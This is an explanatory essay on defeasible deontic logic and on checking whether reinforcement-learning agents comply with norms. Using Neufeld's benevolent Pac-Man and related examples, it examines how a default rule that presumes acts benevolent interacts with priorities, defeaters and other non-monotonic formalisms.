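# Presumed benevolent unless shown otherwise: default rules in deontic logic and the checking of norm compliance

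## Norms, exceptions and a duty without a definition

Deontic logic is the branch of formal logic that deals with obligation, prohibition and permission. Philosophers developed it to study moral and legal reasoning, and computer scientists now also use it to check whether a program or a robot complies with the norms that apply to it. In a *defeasible* deontic logic, further information can overturn a conclusion that held without it. Such a logic can represent rules that have exceptions, as well as presumptions, which are claims that stand as long as there is no evidence against them.

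Presumptions matter when an agent has a duty that nobody has defined. It is easy to state that a machine must be benevolent and fairly easy to name some conduct that is not, but it is harder to define benevolence fully. If the machine does something that is not on the list of bad conduct, a program that checks compliance must still return a verdict. That verdict depends on how the program treats acts that its rules do not cover. One option is a default rule that counts every act as benevolent until evidence defeats that conclusion.

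*Reinforcement Learning Guided by Provable Normative Compliance* (Neufeld, 2022), a paper from TU Wien in Vienna, imposes a duty of benevolence on Pac-Man, the player's character in the arcade game of that name. The example is small enough to follow in full, with norms that fit on three lines, but reading them correctly takes some vocabulary.

### Obligation, prohibition and two kinds of permission

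A regulative norm obliges, forbids or permits something. Most have a condition, as in "if someone gives you a present, you ought to thank them". Logicians write O(p|q) for "p is obligatory when q holds", and F(p|q) and P(p|q) for the corresponding prohibition and permission. The sign ⊤ stands for a condition that always holds, so O(p|⊤) is an unconditional obligation. Prohibition needs no separate theory, because forbidding p is the same as requiring that p not be the case. F(p|q) is therefore the same norm as O(¬p|q), where ¬ means "not".

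Some duties bind continuously, such as wearing a helmet while cycling, while others only have to be fulfilled at some point, such as a promise to do the shopping. Neufeld's doctoral dissertation, *Norm Compliance for Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2023), deals only with continuous duties, which the literature calls maintenance obligations. This restriction makes compliance considerably easier to check, because an inspector can judge each action in the situation in which the agent took it, without waiting to see whether the agent fulfils the duty later.

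The word "permitted" has two senses. An act is weakly permitted when no norm in force forbids it, even if nobody has granted permission. A pedestrian may whistle in the street, for example, because no rule is against it. Weak permission of p is written ¬O(¬p), meaning that there is no obligation to refrain from p. Strong permission exists only where someone has stated it, and it normally works as an exception. A sign that reads "no entry except for deliveries" gives delivery drivers a strong permission, which overrides the prohibition for them and leaves it in force for everybody else.

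Weak permission is only the absence of a prohibition, so it disappears once a prohibition covers the act. Strong permission survives and overrides the prohibition in the cases the permission covers. Nobody can violate either kind of permission, so a person who may enter a room but stays outside has broken no norm.

### Norms that define

Regulative norms often contain words for things an observer could not measure directly, such as "speeding" or "privacy". A constitutive norm connects such words to more concrete ones, in the form "in context C, X counts as Y". For example, driving at 65 km/h counts as speeding, and a B+ counts as a good grade at the bachelor's level. Neufeld writes such a norm as C(X, Y), omitting the context when it does not matter.

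The form goes back to the philosopher John Searle, as does the distinction between brute and institutional facts. Brute facts, such as the location of the geomagnetic north pole (Neufeld's example), hold whether or not there are human institutions. Institutional facts, such as the fact that a driver was speeding, make sense only against the background of an institution, in this case traffic regulations. Constitutive norms allow a reasoner to derive institutional facts from brute ones, and more abstract institutional facts from those.

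Because of these connections, a checker cannot take the regulative norms one at a time. Neufeld (2024), in *Learning Normative Behaviour Through Automated Theorem Proving*, shows this with two norms about medical records. The first prohibits violating patient privacy. Under the second, a constitutive norm, accessing file X counts as violating patient privacy. If somebody accesses file X, the prohibition alone does not reveal a breach, because it does not mention files. The checker also needs the constitutive norm to classify the access as a violation of privacy and therefore a breach. Forbidding access to file X outright would save a step but omit the reason for the prohibition, and Neufeld counts the visibility of such reasons as an advantage of the longer version.

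Norms can also conflict. Speeding is forbidden, yet a parent driving a dying child to hospital ought to speed. Something has to determine which norm prevails, such as a ranking that places the second above the first. A normative system therefore consists of a set of norms and a way of settling conflicts between them.

### Why conclusions must be open to withdrawal

Neufeld considers a traffic regulation that forbids drivers to proceed at a red light but permits them to turn right at a red light if it is safe to do so. A human driver understands at once that the permission is an exception to the prohibition. An automated vehicle needs a constitutive norm under which turning right counts as proceeding, because otherwise the prohibition and the permission would concern two unrelated manoeuvres. It also needs information about what is safe, and Neufeld suggests a norm under which moving within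 one metre of another object counts as unsafe.

At first, the vehicle has established that the light is red and that the planned manoeuvre is a right turn. Turning right is proceeding, and proceeding at a red light is forbidden, so the vehicle should conclude that the turn is forbidden. It then establishes that the turn is also safe. The permission now applies, so the vehicle should withdraw its earlier conclusion because of this new information, even though everything it had already established is still true.

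Classical logic, the logic of mathematical proof, does not allow this. In classical logic, a conclusion follows from some premises if it is true in every situation in which the premises are true. Additional premises can rule out some of these situations but cannot add new ones, so the conclusion remains true in all those that are left. Logicians call this property monotonicity. If φ follows from a set of premises Γ₁, then φ also follows from Γ₁ together with any further set Γ₂. This is right for mathematics, since no later discovery should undo a valid proof. In the case of the right turn, however, the prohibition still follows after the permission is added, so the system implies both that the turn is forbidden and that it is not. Since everything follows from a contradiction in classical logic, the system is then useless as a guide.

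Standard deontic logic, the textbook system, has the same difficulty because it is classical logic with an obligation operator added. One of its axioms is O(p) → ¬O(¬p), which means that if p is obligatory, its opposite is not. Two conflicting obligations therefore produce a contradiction, and so does a prohibition combined with a permission meant to override it. Neufeld's dissertation gives this as a main reason for choosing another logic.

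Classical logic can avoid the contradiction if the rule is drafted more carefully, with the exception written into the prohibition, so that drivers may not proceed at a red light unless they are turning right and it is safe. But the rewritten rule yields a prohibition only after the exception has been excluded, so it gives no answer when a vehicle is about to turn right and the turn has not yet been shown to be safe or unsafe. The intended reading is that the driver must wait until the turn has proved safe. Each new exception also requires rewriting the rule, and laws and social norms change often enough for this to matter.

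Non-monotonic logics give up the property that causes the trouble, so a reasoner can draw a conclusion from incomplete information and withdraw it on learning more. In the standard example, a reasoner who knows only that an animal is a bird can reasonably assume that it can fly. On learning that it is a penguin, the reasoner drops the assumption, although the animal is still a bird and most birds still fly. In the red-light case, the prohibition holds by default, but the permission defeats it once the permission's condition is met.

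Neufeld's version of this idea draws on three earlier pieces of work. In 1980 Raymond Reiter published a logic of defaults, whose rules permit a conclusion as long as it is consistent with everything else one believes. These rules can support several incompatible sets of beliefs, and the logic has no way to choose between them. Donald Nute's defeasible logic, set out at length in a 1994 handbook chapter, uses priorities to decide between the rules for a claim and the rules against it. It has rules with exceptions, rules without exceptions, and rules that can only block a conclusion. From the 2000s onwards, Guido Governatori, Antonino Rotolo and colleagues extended defeasible logic to obligations and permissions in a series of papers, including one from 2013 on how to compute weak and strong permissions.

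Another difficulty in the traffic example is that the right to turn depends on the turn being safe, but the only norm about safety describes a way of being unsafe. A turn may be unsafe even if there is no object within a metre of the car, because a lorry may be twenty metres away and approaching fast. Neufeld presents the one-metre norm as one of possibly many conditions. Unless someone supplies a positive definition of safety, the vehicle must either presume safety when it finds no sign of danger or never turn right on red.

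### Pac-Man's duty

The Pac-Man case is the purest example of the same difficulty. Pac-Man moves through a maze and eats food pellets worth 10 points each. He wins the game and another 500 points by eating all of them, and he loses one point per time step. Ghosts wander the maze, and if he collides with one, he loses the game and 500 points. But if he eats a special power pellet, the ghosts become "scared" for a while, during which he can eat them for 200 points each. In the small version of the game that Neufeld built for the benevolence norms, with one ghost on a grid of five cells by three, the best possible score is 799 if Pac-Man eats the ghost and 599 if he doesn't. An agent that aims only to maximize its score therefore has a good reason to eat ghosts.

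Neufeld's Pac-Man learns to play by reinforcement learning, in which an agent improves by trial and error. A *state* is the situation the agent is in, such as the positions of Pac-Man and the ghosts and whether the ghosts are scared. An *action* is something the agent can do in a state. In *A Normative Supervisor for Reinforcement Learning Agents*, by Neufeld, Bartocci and colleagues, Pac-Man can move north, south, east or west, or stop. A *reward* is a positive or negative number that the agent receives after an action, and here it comes from the game's score. A *policy* assigns an action to every state. During training the agent estimates the long-run reward of each action in each state, usually giving somewhat less weight to rewards in the distant future, and it arrives at a policy that picks the action with the highest estimate. This procedure doesn't refer to norms, so they have to come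 from outside, as judgements on particular actions in particular states.

Neufeld's norms of benevolence are these:

1. Pac-Man must be benevolent at all times: O(benevolent|⊤).
2. Eating a person counts as not being benevolent: C(eat(person), ¬benevolent).
3. Eating a blue ghost counts as eating a person: C(eat(blueGhost), eat(person)).

Further constitutive norms connect the third to the game, so that moving into the cell of a scared ghost counts as eating it. Neufeld intended the norms together to have the same effect as an older, simpler one, the "vegan" rule that Pac-Man must not eat ghosts, but through more abstract concepts. When Pac-Man moves into the cell of the scared blue ghost, their positions are brute facts. From these it follows that he has eaten a blue ghost, hence that he has eaten a person, and hence that he has not been benevolent, although the first norm requires him to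 be. Neufeld also tried a fourth norm that explicitly permits eating the blue ghost, a strong permission that overrides the prohibition the other norms jointly imply.

Most of Pac-Man's moves have nothing to do with eating ghosts. Suppose that he steps north into a cell that contains only a food pellet, with the ghost in the far corner of the maze. No constitutive norm leads from this step to the eating of a person, so there is no ground for concluding that it was not benevolent. There is also no ground for concluding that it was, because the norms, as Neufeld acknowledges, contain no explicit definition of benevolence, only a description of behaviour that lacks it. Eating a person is not benevolent, but it does not follow that every other act is. The list of non-benevolent acts may be incomplete, and Neufeld expressly leaves room for constitutive norms that would extend it.

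Whether Pac-Man did his duty when he stepped north depends on how compliance is checked. No norm forbids the step, so it is weakly permitted, and by that test he seems to have done nothing wrong. But he was also obliged to be benevolent at that moment, and nothing shows that he was. The same would be true if he had gone south or stayed where he was. If compliance requires showing that he was benevolent, he could therefore never comply with the first norm, however harmlessly he behaved.

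Weak permission does not remove the difficulty. It is a convention for acts that the regulative norms do not mention, and it settles what Pac-Man may do. The second view depends on whether the step was in fact benevolent, and no convention for gaps in the constitutive norms is as well established. A default rule would supply one by counting the step as benevolent unless there is evidence to the contrary. The norms that Neufeld published in 2022 do not include such a rule, and the compliance test in that paper does not need it, because it penalises an action only if the norms provably forbid it. Without the rule, a checker that requires proof of benevolence would have to classify every move in the game as a violation.

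## How the logic draws and withdraws the conclusion

In the defeasible deontic logic that Neufeld's agents use, a presumption of benevolence is a single short rule. A few proof conditions determine whether the rule yields a conclusion in a given situation, and they are simple enough to apply by hand.

### Facts, rules and priorities

The logic works on a *defeasible theory*, which consists of a set of facts F, a set of regulative rules RO, a set of constitutive rules RC and a priority relation >. The facts describe the situation, for example that Pac-Man has moved north. If rules r and s both apply but have contradictory conclusions, the priority r > s means that r overrides s. Facts and conclusions are always single statements, such as "benevolent", or the negation of one. The language has no way to assert "p or q", and this simplicity helps keep the reasoning fast.

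A rule consists of conditions, an arrow and a conclusion, and the arrow shows what kind of rule it is. A strict rule (→) has no exceptions. The conclusion of a defeasible rule (⇒) holds unless there is evidence to the contrary. A defeater (⇝) can block a conclusion but cannot establish the opposite one. Neufeld gives an example of each: sparrow →C bird, bird ⇒C fly and penguin ⇝C ¬fly. The last rule stops a reasoner from inferring that a penguin flies, but it does not prove that the penguin is flightless.

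The subscript C marks a rule about what is the case, and O marks a rule about what is obligatory. The conditional obligation O(p|q) becomes q ⇒O p, and the prohibition F(p|q) becomes q ⇒O ¬p. A strong permission is a defeater, q ⇝O p, because it only blocks a prohibition. A rule with no conditions has nothing to the left of the arrow and always applies. A default rule is a defeasible rule with no conditions.

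With a default rule added, Pac-Man's norms look like this:

- the duty: ⇒O benevolent
- the presumption: ⇒C benevolent
- the person rule: eat(person) →C ¬benevolent
- the ghost rule: eat(blueGhost) →C eat(person)

The duty and the presumption differ by one letter. No matter what Pac-Man does, a program can conclude from the duty that he ought to be benevolent. It can also conclude from the presumption that he is being benevolent, unless something defeats that conclusion.

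The type of arrow in the presumption also matters. If it were strict, every act would provably be benevolent, and eating the ghost would produce a contradiction. If it were a defeater, no act would provably be benevolent, because a defeater can only block conclusions.

### When a conclusion is provable

The logic distinguishes two grades of proof. A statement p is *definitely* provable, written +∆p, if it is a fact or the conclusion of a strict rule whose conditions are all definitely provable. The mark −∆p means that a search through the facts and strict rules has ruled out such a proof.

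*Defeasible* provability, +∂p, is the grade that matters for presumptions. In the version that Neufeld gives in the dissertation, p is defeasibly provable if it is definitely provable or if it meets all of these conditions:

1. At least one strict or defeasible rule for p applies, which means that all of the rule's conditions are defeasibly provable.
2. The opposite, ¬p, is not definitely provable (−∆¬p).
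3. Every rule for ¬p, including defeaters, either fails to apply or loses to a stronger rule. It fails to apply if at least one of its conditions carries the mark −∂. It loses if some strict or defeasible rule for p applies and has priority over it.

The tags carry the same subscripts as the rules. To prove +∂C benevolent, a program considers only constitutive rules for and against "benevolent", and to prove +∂O benevolent, it considers only regulative ones. The two kinds of rule can still interact, because a rule may have an obligation among its conditions, which the program must prove before applying the rule.

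Neufeld describes such a proof as an argument in three phases. The arguer gives a reason for the conclusion, collects every possible counter-argument, and then answers each one, either by showing that its conditions do not hold, which is called undercutting, or by giving a stronger argument for the conclusion.

The conditions for the mark −∂p mirror those for +∂p. First, p must not be definitely provable. Second, at least one of the following must be true: no strict or defeasible rule for p applies, ¬p is definitely provable, or some rule for ¬p applies and no applicable rule for p has priority over it.

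No statement can carry both +∂ and −∂. In a consistent theory, if ¬p is proved, then −∂p also holds. The reverse is not true, since p and ¬p can both carry −∂. This happens whenever two rules of equal standing conflict, and the program then concludes neither p nor ¬p.

The mark −∂ also requires more than the absence of a proof. Suppose the only rules about two concepts were that kind acts count as benevolent and that benevolent acts count as kind. Proving either "kind" or "benevolent" would require an earlier proof of the other, so neither has a proof. But refuting either one would require an earlier refutation of the other, so neither can receive the mark −∂, and a compliance check that looks for −∂ would find nothing. The presumption would break the circle, because it supports "benevolent" without any conditions.

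### A harmless step, then the ghost

Suppose that Pac-Man steps north into a cell with a food pellet. The only fact is "north", and the proof runs as follows:

1. +∂O benevolent. The duty has no conditions, and no regulative rule opposes it.
2. −∆C eat(blueGhost) and −∂C eat(blueGhost). It is not a fact, and no rule has it as a conclusion.
3. −∆C eat(person) and −∂C eat(person). The ghost rule is the only rule for it, and its condition has just failed.
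4. −∆C ¬benevolent. The person rule is the only rule for it, and it requires that Pac-Man has eaten a person.
5. +∂C benevolent. The presumption applies, the opposite is not definitely provable, and the only opposing rule does not apply.

The fifth line settles the question the published norms left open. With it, the program proves that Pac-Man ought to be benevolent and that he is benevolent.

Now suppose that the step takes him into the cell of the scared blue ghost. To keep the proof short, the eating of the ghost can go in directly as a fact, although in the game it follows from the positions of the two characters:

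1. +∆C eat(blueGhost), because it is a fact.
2. +∆C eat(person), by the ghost rule.
3. +∆C ¬benevolent, by the person rule.
4. −∂C benevolent. The opposite is definitely provable, so the presumption fails the second condition.
5. +∂O benevolent, exactly as before.

The second theory contains everything in the first and one fact more. The presumption is still among the rules, and it still applies, but it no longer yields its conclusion. The duty is unaffected, because facts about what Pac-Man did cannot oppose a regulative rule. A program therefore ends up with an obligation to be benevolent alongside a proof that he was not. (How such pairs of conclusions become verdicts is a separate matter.)

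A chain of strict rules that starts from a fact gives a definite proof, and a definite proof defeats any default, so no priority was needed to defeat the presumption. The compliance check uses a separate theory for each action, so Pac-Man is presumed benevolent again at the next move.

A computer can draw these conclusions quickly. Neufeld measures the size of a theory as the number of distinct atomic statements plus the number of rules. The ghost theory has four of each, so its size is eight. Governatori and Rotolo proved that a program can compute all definite and defeasible conclusions in time proportional to this size. The proof works by rewriting the theory without priorities or defeaters and then drawing the conclusions from the simpler theory, and each step takes linear time. SPINdle, the open-source theorem prover that Neufeld uses, can process theories with thousands of rules in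 less than three seconds.

The guarantee covers one theory, and hence one situation. Checking every possible situation in advance takes much more computation, because n yes-or-no features of the environment give 2ⁿ sets of facts, each with its own theory. Twenty features give more than a million theories.

### The presumption in print

The norms for benevolent Pac-Man in the dissertation's case-study chapter do not include the rule ⇒C benevolent. They consist of the duty and constitutive norms of the same form as those above. Neufeld's 2024 paper has no default for benevolence either, and its example of a default assumption is that birds fly.

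A rule of exactly this form has been published for a different duty. *On Normative Reinforcement Learning via Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Neufeld, Bartocci and Ciabattoni, 2022) describes a game in which a merchant crosses a forest, gathers wood and ore, and sells them at a market. The merchant must be environmentally friendly (⇒O env). The paper also contains the rule ⇒C env, which the dissertation explains as meaning that someone is environmentally friendly unless they are doing something explicitly harmful to the environment. Deforestation counts as not environmentally friendly (deforest →C ¬env), and picking up wood counts as deforestation. As an exception, a merchant who carries no wood may pick some up.

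The merchant's duty concerns the environment, while the exception is a permission to pick up wood. An ordinary permission would block a prohibition on picking up wood, but the act would still count as deforestation, so the presumption would still be withdrawn. In the dissertation, Neufeld instead uses a defeater that blocks the conclusion that the merchant picks up wood if the merchant has permission to do so. This works only if the action itself can be defeated, so the algorithm enters it as a defeasible rule, ⇒C pickup, and not as a fact.

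When a merchant without wood picks some up, the permission holds and the defeater applies, so the program cannot prove that the merchant picked anything up. It then has no grounds to conclude deforestation, and the merchant is still presumed benevolent. This is the intended outcome, but the program reaches it without counting a pickup that did happen.

If the merchant already has wood, the permission does not apply. The program can then prove defeasibly that the merchant picks up wood and, from this, that deforestation occurs. This triggers the strict rule deforest →C ¬env, but a strict rule gives a definite conclusion only if its conditions are definite. Here it acts as a defeasible rule and conflicts with the presumption ⇒C env. Neither has priority, so the proof conditions mark both env and ¬env as −∂. The program no longer concludes that the merchant is environmentally friendly, but it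 does not conclude the opposite either.

Neufeld's algorithm still treats this as a violation, because it requires only that the content of an obligation remain unproved. A test that required proof of the opposite would find no violation unless the rule about deforestation had priority over the presumption. Entering the action as a fact, as Neufeld does in 2024, would also prove ¬env. But then the defeater would have no effect, since nothing defeats a fact, and the merchant with a permission would be in breach too.

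### Pushing someone out of the way

Eating people is an easy case, because no circumstance in Pac-Man's norms makes it benevolent. Most descriptions of bad conduct have exceptions. Pushing a person is usually not benevolent, but pushing someone out of the path of a car is. Suppose that a robot works with these rules:

- the presumption: ⇒C benevolent
- the pushing rule: push ⇒C ¬benevolent
- the rescue rule: push, car ⇒C benevolent

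Here "car" means that the person was in the path of a car and the push moved them out of it. The result depends on the priorities:

| Rules and priorities | Push, no car | Push out of a car's path |
|---|---|---|
| No priorities | no conclusion | no conclusion |
| Pushing rule > presumption | not benevolent | no conclusion |
| Pushing rule > presumption, rescue rule > pushing rule | not benevolent | benevolent |
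| Pushing rule strict | not benevolent | not benevolent |

Without priorities, the logic leaves even an ordinary shove undecided, because the presumption and the pushing rule both apply and neither overrides the other. The proof conditions do not give specific evidence priority over a presumption. They also do not give a more specific rule priority over a more general one, so the rescue rule does not override the pushing rule just because it includes the same condition and adds another. If the author of the norms wants evidence to outweigh presumptions and exceptions to outweigh general rules, they have to state this in the priority relation.

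When the pushing rule outranks the presumption, a shove counts as not benevolent. A rescue remains undecided, because the rescue rule also applies and is as strong as the pushing rule. The program concludes that the rescue was benevolent only when the rescue rule outranks the pushing rule. The presumption also supports this conclusion, and the third condition allows one rule to support a conclusion while another defeats the opposing rule.

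In the last row the pushing rule is strict. The push is a fact, so ¬benevolent is definitely provable, and no priority can make the rescue rule prevail. A strict rule is therefore safe only for conduct that has no exceptions. Making the rescue rule strict as well would be worse, because a rescue would then be definitely benevolent and definitely not benevolent. The dissertation's definition of a consistent theory allows this case, because it requires only that the facts contain no contradictory pair and that the priorities are not circular. *Enforcing ethical goals over reinforcement-learning policies* (Neufeld, Bartocci and colleagues, 2022) also requires the facts and strict rules to be consistent with each other, which prevents this contradiction. Without the ban on circular priorities, the pushing rule and the rescue rule could each have priority over the other. Each would then defeat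 the other, and both conclusions would be provable.

### Bringing the presumption back

The rescue rule gives a positive reason to call the push benevolent. Weaker evidence may only remove the objection to calling it benevolent. For example, if the robot pushed someone lightly in a crowded lift, the push wasn't an act of kindness, but it hardly shows a lack of kindness. We would expect the presumption of benevolence to return once the objection is removed. Logicians call this reinstatement, and whether it happens depends on where the exception attacks.

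Writing the exception in the obvious way, as a defeater against the conclusion of the pushing rule (push, lift ⇝C benevolent), stops the program from proving that the push was not benevolent. But under the dissertation's conditions, the program cannot prove that the push was benevolent either. The pushing rule still applies and opposes the presumption of benevolence, and only a strict or defeasible rule with priority, not a defeater, could override it.

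The result changes if the norms contain an intermediate step. Suppose that pushing defeasibly counts as harming, and that harming defeasibly counts as not being benevolent. The second rule has priority over the presumption, and a defeater blocks the conclusion of harm when the push happens in a crowded lift. The program then cannot prove harm, so the second rule does not apply. No other rule opposes the presumption, and the program concludes that the push was benevolent. An exception therefore restores the presumption if it keeps the opposing rule from applying, but not if it only blocks that rule's conclusion.

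The published definitions differ slightly on this point. For obligations, Neufeld and colleagues allow a defeater with priority to beat an opposing strict or defeasible rule. If constitutive rules worked the same way, the defeater in the lift example would be enough to restore the presumption, provided it outranked the pushing rule. Anyone who relies on presumptions therefore needs to know which version a theorem prover implements, because the same norms could make the push benevolent under one version and leave it undecided under the other.

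### The same conflict in other formalisms

Defeasible deontic logic draws no conclusion when a conflict is unresolved. Other logics of defaults handle such conflicts differently, as the rescue example shows.

Reiter's logic expresses a presumption as a *normal default*, A : B / B, which permits the conclusion B if A holds and B is consistent with the reasoner's other beliefs. In the presumption of benevolence, A is empty and B is "benevolent". A reasoner applies defaults until no more can be consistently added, and the resulting set of beliefs is an *extension*. The order of application can matter, and in the rescue without priorities it leads to two different extensions. In one, the push was benevolent, so the pushing default cannot be applied. In the other, the push was not benevolent, so the presumption and the rescue default cannot be applied.

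A bold reasoner may then pick one extension, while a cautious one accepts only the conclusions that all extensions share. Neither the cautious reasoner nor a program that uses defeasible deontic logic draws a conclusion about benevolence, but they differ on other conclusions. Suppose a robot must log every benevolent push as an intervention and every push that is not benevolent as an incident. Each extension contains a duty to make a log entry, so the cautious reasoner accepts that duty. In defeasible deontic logic, neither logging rule applies because the program can't prove either rule's condition, so no duty to log follows. The author of the norms would have to add a rule that requires a log entry for every push.

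Reiter's logic also allows reasoning backwards if the constitutive norms are written as ordinary logical implications. "Whoever eats a person is not benevolent" is then equivalent to "whoever is benevolent does not eat a person". From the presumption that Pac-Man is benevolent, it follows that he has eaten neither a person nor a blue ghost, so a presumption about how to classify his conduct leads to a claim about what he did. If a fallible sensor reports that he ate the ghost, and this report is itself a default, then in at least one extension the presumption of benevolence overrides the report. In defeasible deontic logic, rules apply in one direction only. The program would accept the sensor's report, since no rule opposes it, and the conflict would only be about whether Pac-Man is benevolent. An author can get a similar effect in Reiter's logic by writing the constitutive norms as defaults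 too.

In *Reasons as Defaults* (2012), the philosopher John Horty adds priorities to a logic like Reiter's. If the rescue default outranks the pushing default, the only extension left is the one in which the push was benevolent. If neither outranks the other, there are again two extensions. Horty considers two ways to derive obligations from extensions. On the first, a person ought to do whatever some extension supports, so two equally strong norms can create a real conflict of duties. On the second, a person ought to do only what every extension supports. If one norm requires a guard to open a gate and an equally strong one requires the guard to keep it shut, the first reading gives the guard both duties. The second gives the guard neither, as does defeasible deontic logic. The choice matters for compliance checks because a guard who has neither duty violates neither, whether the gate is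 open or shut.

Alternative extensions also make conclusions harder to compute. Georg Gottlob proved in 1992 that, for Reiter's logic, deciding whether a statement belongs to some extension is in general among the hardest problems in a class that most computer scientists believe to be harder than NP. Defeasible deontic logic avoids this difficulty because it never constructs the alternatives.

*Negation as failure*, which is standard in logic programming languages such as Prolog, is the device most similar to the presumption. In these languages, "not p" succeeds when an attempt to prove p fails. A programmer can write one rule that an act is benevolent if the program fails to prove it harmful, and another that a push is harmful. The program then concludes that a harmless step is benevolent and a push is not. The way the rules are written gives evidence priority over the presumption, since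 only the rule for "benevolent" contains a "not". To handle the rescue, the programmer has to add an exception to the rule about pushing.

A problem arises when both rules contain a "not", so that an act is benevolent unless harmful and a push is harmful unless benevolent. A simple Prolog program will then loop forever when queried whether a push is benevolent. The stable-model semantics, a widely used interpretation of such programs, gives two alternative answers, much like Reiter's extensions. Under the well-founded semantics, another common interpretation, "the push is benevolent" and "the push is harmful" both remain undefined.

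Defeasible deontic logic makes more limited use of the failure to prove something. A program establishes −∂C benevolent during a proof, but Neufeld points out that this result cannot be a condition of another rule. The norms therefore cannot contain a rule of the form "if it is not provable that the agent was benevolent, a violation has occurred". A compliance checker has to apply that test from outside, after the theorem prover has finished.

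## What is presumed, and when presuming it is reasonable

The rule ⇒C benevolent presumes a fact about the agent's conduct. It is easy to confuse with two other defaults. Weak permission in effect presumes that the agent may do whatever no norm forbids. The rule ⇒O benevolent imposes a duty to be benevolent, which holds by default until another norm lifts it. In an ordinary situation all three hold at once, so the differences appear only in more unusual cases.

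### A fact, a permission and a duty

Imagine a robot that works at a sports club under these rules:

- the duty: ⇒O benevolent
- the presumption: ⇒C benevolent
- the punching rule: punch →C ¬benevolent
- the lawn rule: ⇒O ¬lawn
- the ring rule: ring ⇝O ¬benevolent

The lawn rule forbids walking on the lawn. The ring rule gives the robot a strong permission not to be benevolent inside the boxing ring, so that members can spar with it.

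| What the robot does | Does it count as benevolent? | Is it permitted? | Is the duty of benevolence in force? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crosses an empty hall | yes | yes | yes |
| Walks across the lawn | yes | no | yes |
| Punches a sparring partner in the ring | no | yes | no |
| Punches a visitor at the bar | no | no | yes |

Walking on the lawn hurts nobody, so it can still be presumed benevolent, but it can't be presumed permitted because a norm forbids it. A punch in a boxing ring is not benevolent, but it is permitted because the ring rule suspends the duty it would otherwise breach. The same punch at a bar breaches that duty because the duty is in force there.

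Evidence about the act defeats the presumed fact, whereas only another norm can defeat the presumed permission or the default duty. Neufeld's dissertation infers the presumed permission from a failed proof instead of stating it as a rule. If the prohibition of p is marked −∂O, then p is weakly permitted. This conclusion is about the norms, so it is correct if they do not forbid p, such as crossing the hall. The presumed fact is about the world and may be false, for example because the robot rolled over somebody's foot and no sensor registered it.

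### Presumptions and generalisations

The arrow ⇒ is also commonly used to state what is typical. *Deontic Paradoxes in ASP with Weak Constraints* (2023), which tests a different logical method on Pac-Man, describes the defeasible rules in Neufeld's logic as statements of typical correlations, such as "birds usually fly". On this reading, ⇒C benevolent would mean that most acts are benevolent. Most of Pac-Man's moves may be benevolent, but that isn't why anyone would adopt the rule.

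The philosopher Edna Ullmann-Margalit's account in *On Presumption* (1983) fits better. Under a presumption, given p, a person should proceed as if q were true until they have sufficient reason to believe that it is not. She wrote that such rules are "concerned not so much with ascertaining facts as with proceeding on them". Courts, for example, have traditionally presumed that someone who has been missing for seven years is dead. The court may have no idea what happened, but the family needs to know whether it can settle the estate. In the presumption of benevolence, p is that the agent has acted, and q is that the act was benevolent.

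A generalisation should fit the statistics, so "birds fly" would be a bad rule for an island where most birds were flightless. A court, however, would still presume the next defendant innocent even if it learned that most defendants were guilty. Ullmann-Margalit justifies a presumption in two stages. First, someone must have to act although deliberation has not settled the matter. Second, there must be a reason to prefer this presumption to its opposite, since a presumption of guilt would also end the jury's uncertainty. Probabilities count at the second stage, but so do values, such as the greater wrong of convicting an innocent person.

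Defeasible deontic logic does not record this difference. A conclusion is marked +∂C whether it rests on a presumption, a generalisation or strong evidence, and any other rule can use it as a condition. Suppose the sports club adds a rule that it ought to thank anyone who does something benevolent (benevolent ⇒O thank). The program will then derive that the club owes the robot thanks for crossing the hall, although the presumption was meant only to keep harmless acts from failing a check, not to serve as evidence of merit. Using a separate term for kindness, with no default attached, would avoid the mistake.

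Theorists also disagree about what entitles anyone to presume. *On the Normativity of Presumptions* (2022) contrasts two answers. For the nineteenth-century rhetorician Richard Whately, a presumption is a supposition that stands until someone brings a sufficient reason against it. Fred Kauffeld, a scholar of argumentation, based ordinary presumptions about people on what those people risk if they don't act as presumed. For instance, pedestrians presume that a driver will stop at a crossing because a driver who failed to stop would face blame or worse. Whately's view fits the rule ⇒C benevolent as written. On Kauffeld's view, somebody would have to be answerable for the agent's conduct before others could presume it benevolent. Pac-Man has no reputation to lose, so the presumption would have to rest on what his designers or operators risk.

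### Concepts that apply unless something defeats them

So far the presumption has been a rule that someone adds to a concept. The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart argued in "The Ascription of Responsibility and Rights" (1949) that some concepts already contain a presumption. His main example was contract. To explain what a contract is, one has to list positive conditions, such as an offer and its acceptance, and then the defences that can defeat a claim even when those conditions hold, such as fraud, duress and intoxication. Lawyers sometimes replace the list of defences with a general requirement of "full and free consent", which Hart thought misleading because the phrase only sums up the absence of those defences. He called concepts like contract defeasible, a term he took from property law, where certain events can end a defeasible interest in land. Loui (1995), in *Hart's Critics on Defeasible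 Concepts and Ascriptivism*, calls the essay perhaps the first clear statement of the idea.

Hart extended the idea from contracts to human action. *Geach and Ascriptivism* (Duarte d'Almeida 2016) recounts Hart's claim that a sentence such as "he hit her" primarily ascribes responsibility for what happened rather than describing it. Peter Geach objected in 1960 that this ignores the difference between calling a thing "P" and predicating "P" of it. Someone who says "if he hit her, she should call the police" predicates hitting of the man but does not accuse him of anything. Yet "he hit her" must mean the same in the conditional as it does on its own, or nobody could infer from the two sentences that she should call the police. Hart accepted the criticism. When he collected his papers on punishment in 1968, he left out the essay that made this claim and explained that he no longer thought its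 main claims defensible.

Duarte d'Almeida argues that Hart was wrong to disown the paper. Even if Hart was right to, his retraction does little damage to defeasibility, which Loui says readers had always found the most agreeable part of the paper. A default for benevolence needs only defeasibility. In defeasible deontic logic, "benevolent" is an ordinary statement that means the same thing whether it is the conclusion of one rule or a condition of another, so Geach's objection does not apply.

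Benevolence is less clearly a concept of Hart's kind. Someone who claims that a contract exists must first show an offer and an acceptance, and only then must the other side raise a defence. The rule ⇒C benevolent has no such first step, though benevolence in ordinary usage seems to require one, something like acting for another's good. We would not call a man benevolent for crossing an empty hall. A rule closer to Hart's model would be help ⇒C benevolent, with defeating conditions such as help given to defraud. Under that rule, Pac-Man's step towards a food pellet would not count as benevolent.

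"Harmless" fits much better than "benevolent". We call an act harmless when we have looked for the usual harms and found none, and there is nothing else to look for. A normative system can still give "benevolent" this thinner sense, since its constitutive norms determine what counts as what. But then a proof that an agent was benevolent shows only that none of the listed harms was found.

### The argument for the default

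The case for the default runs as follows:

1. Nobody can define benevolence fully.
2. People can list failures of benevolence more completely than they can list its instances.
3. An agent must act before all the evidence is in.
4. Therefore, a compliance checker should presume that an act is harmless until there is evidence of harm.

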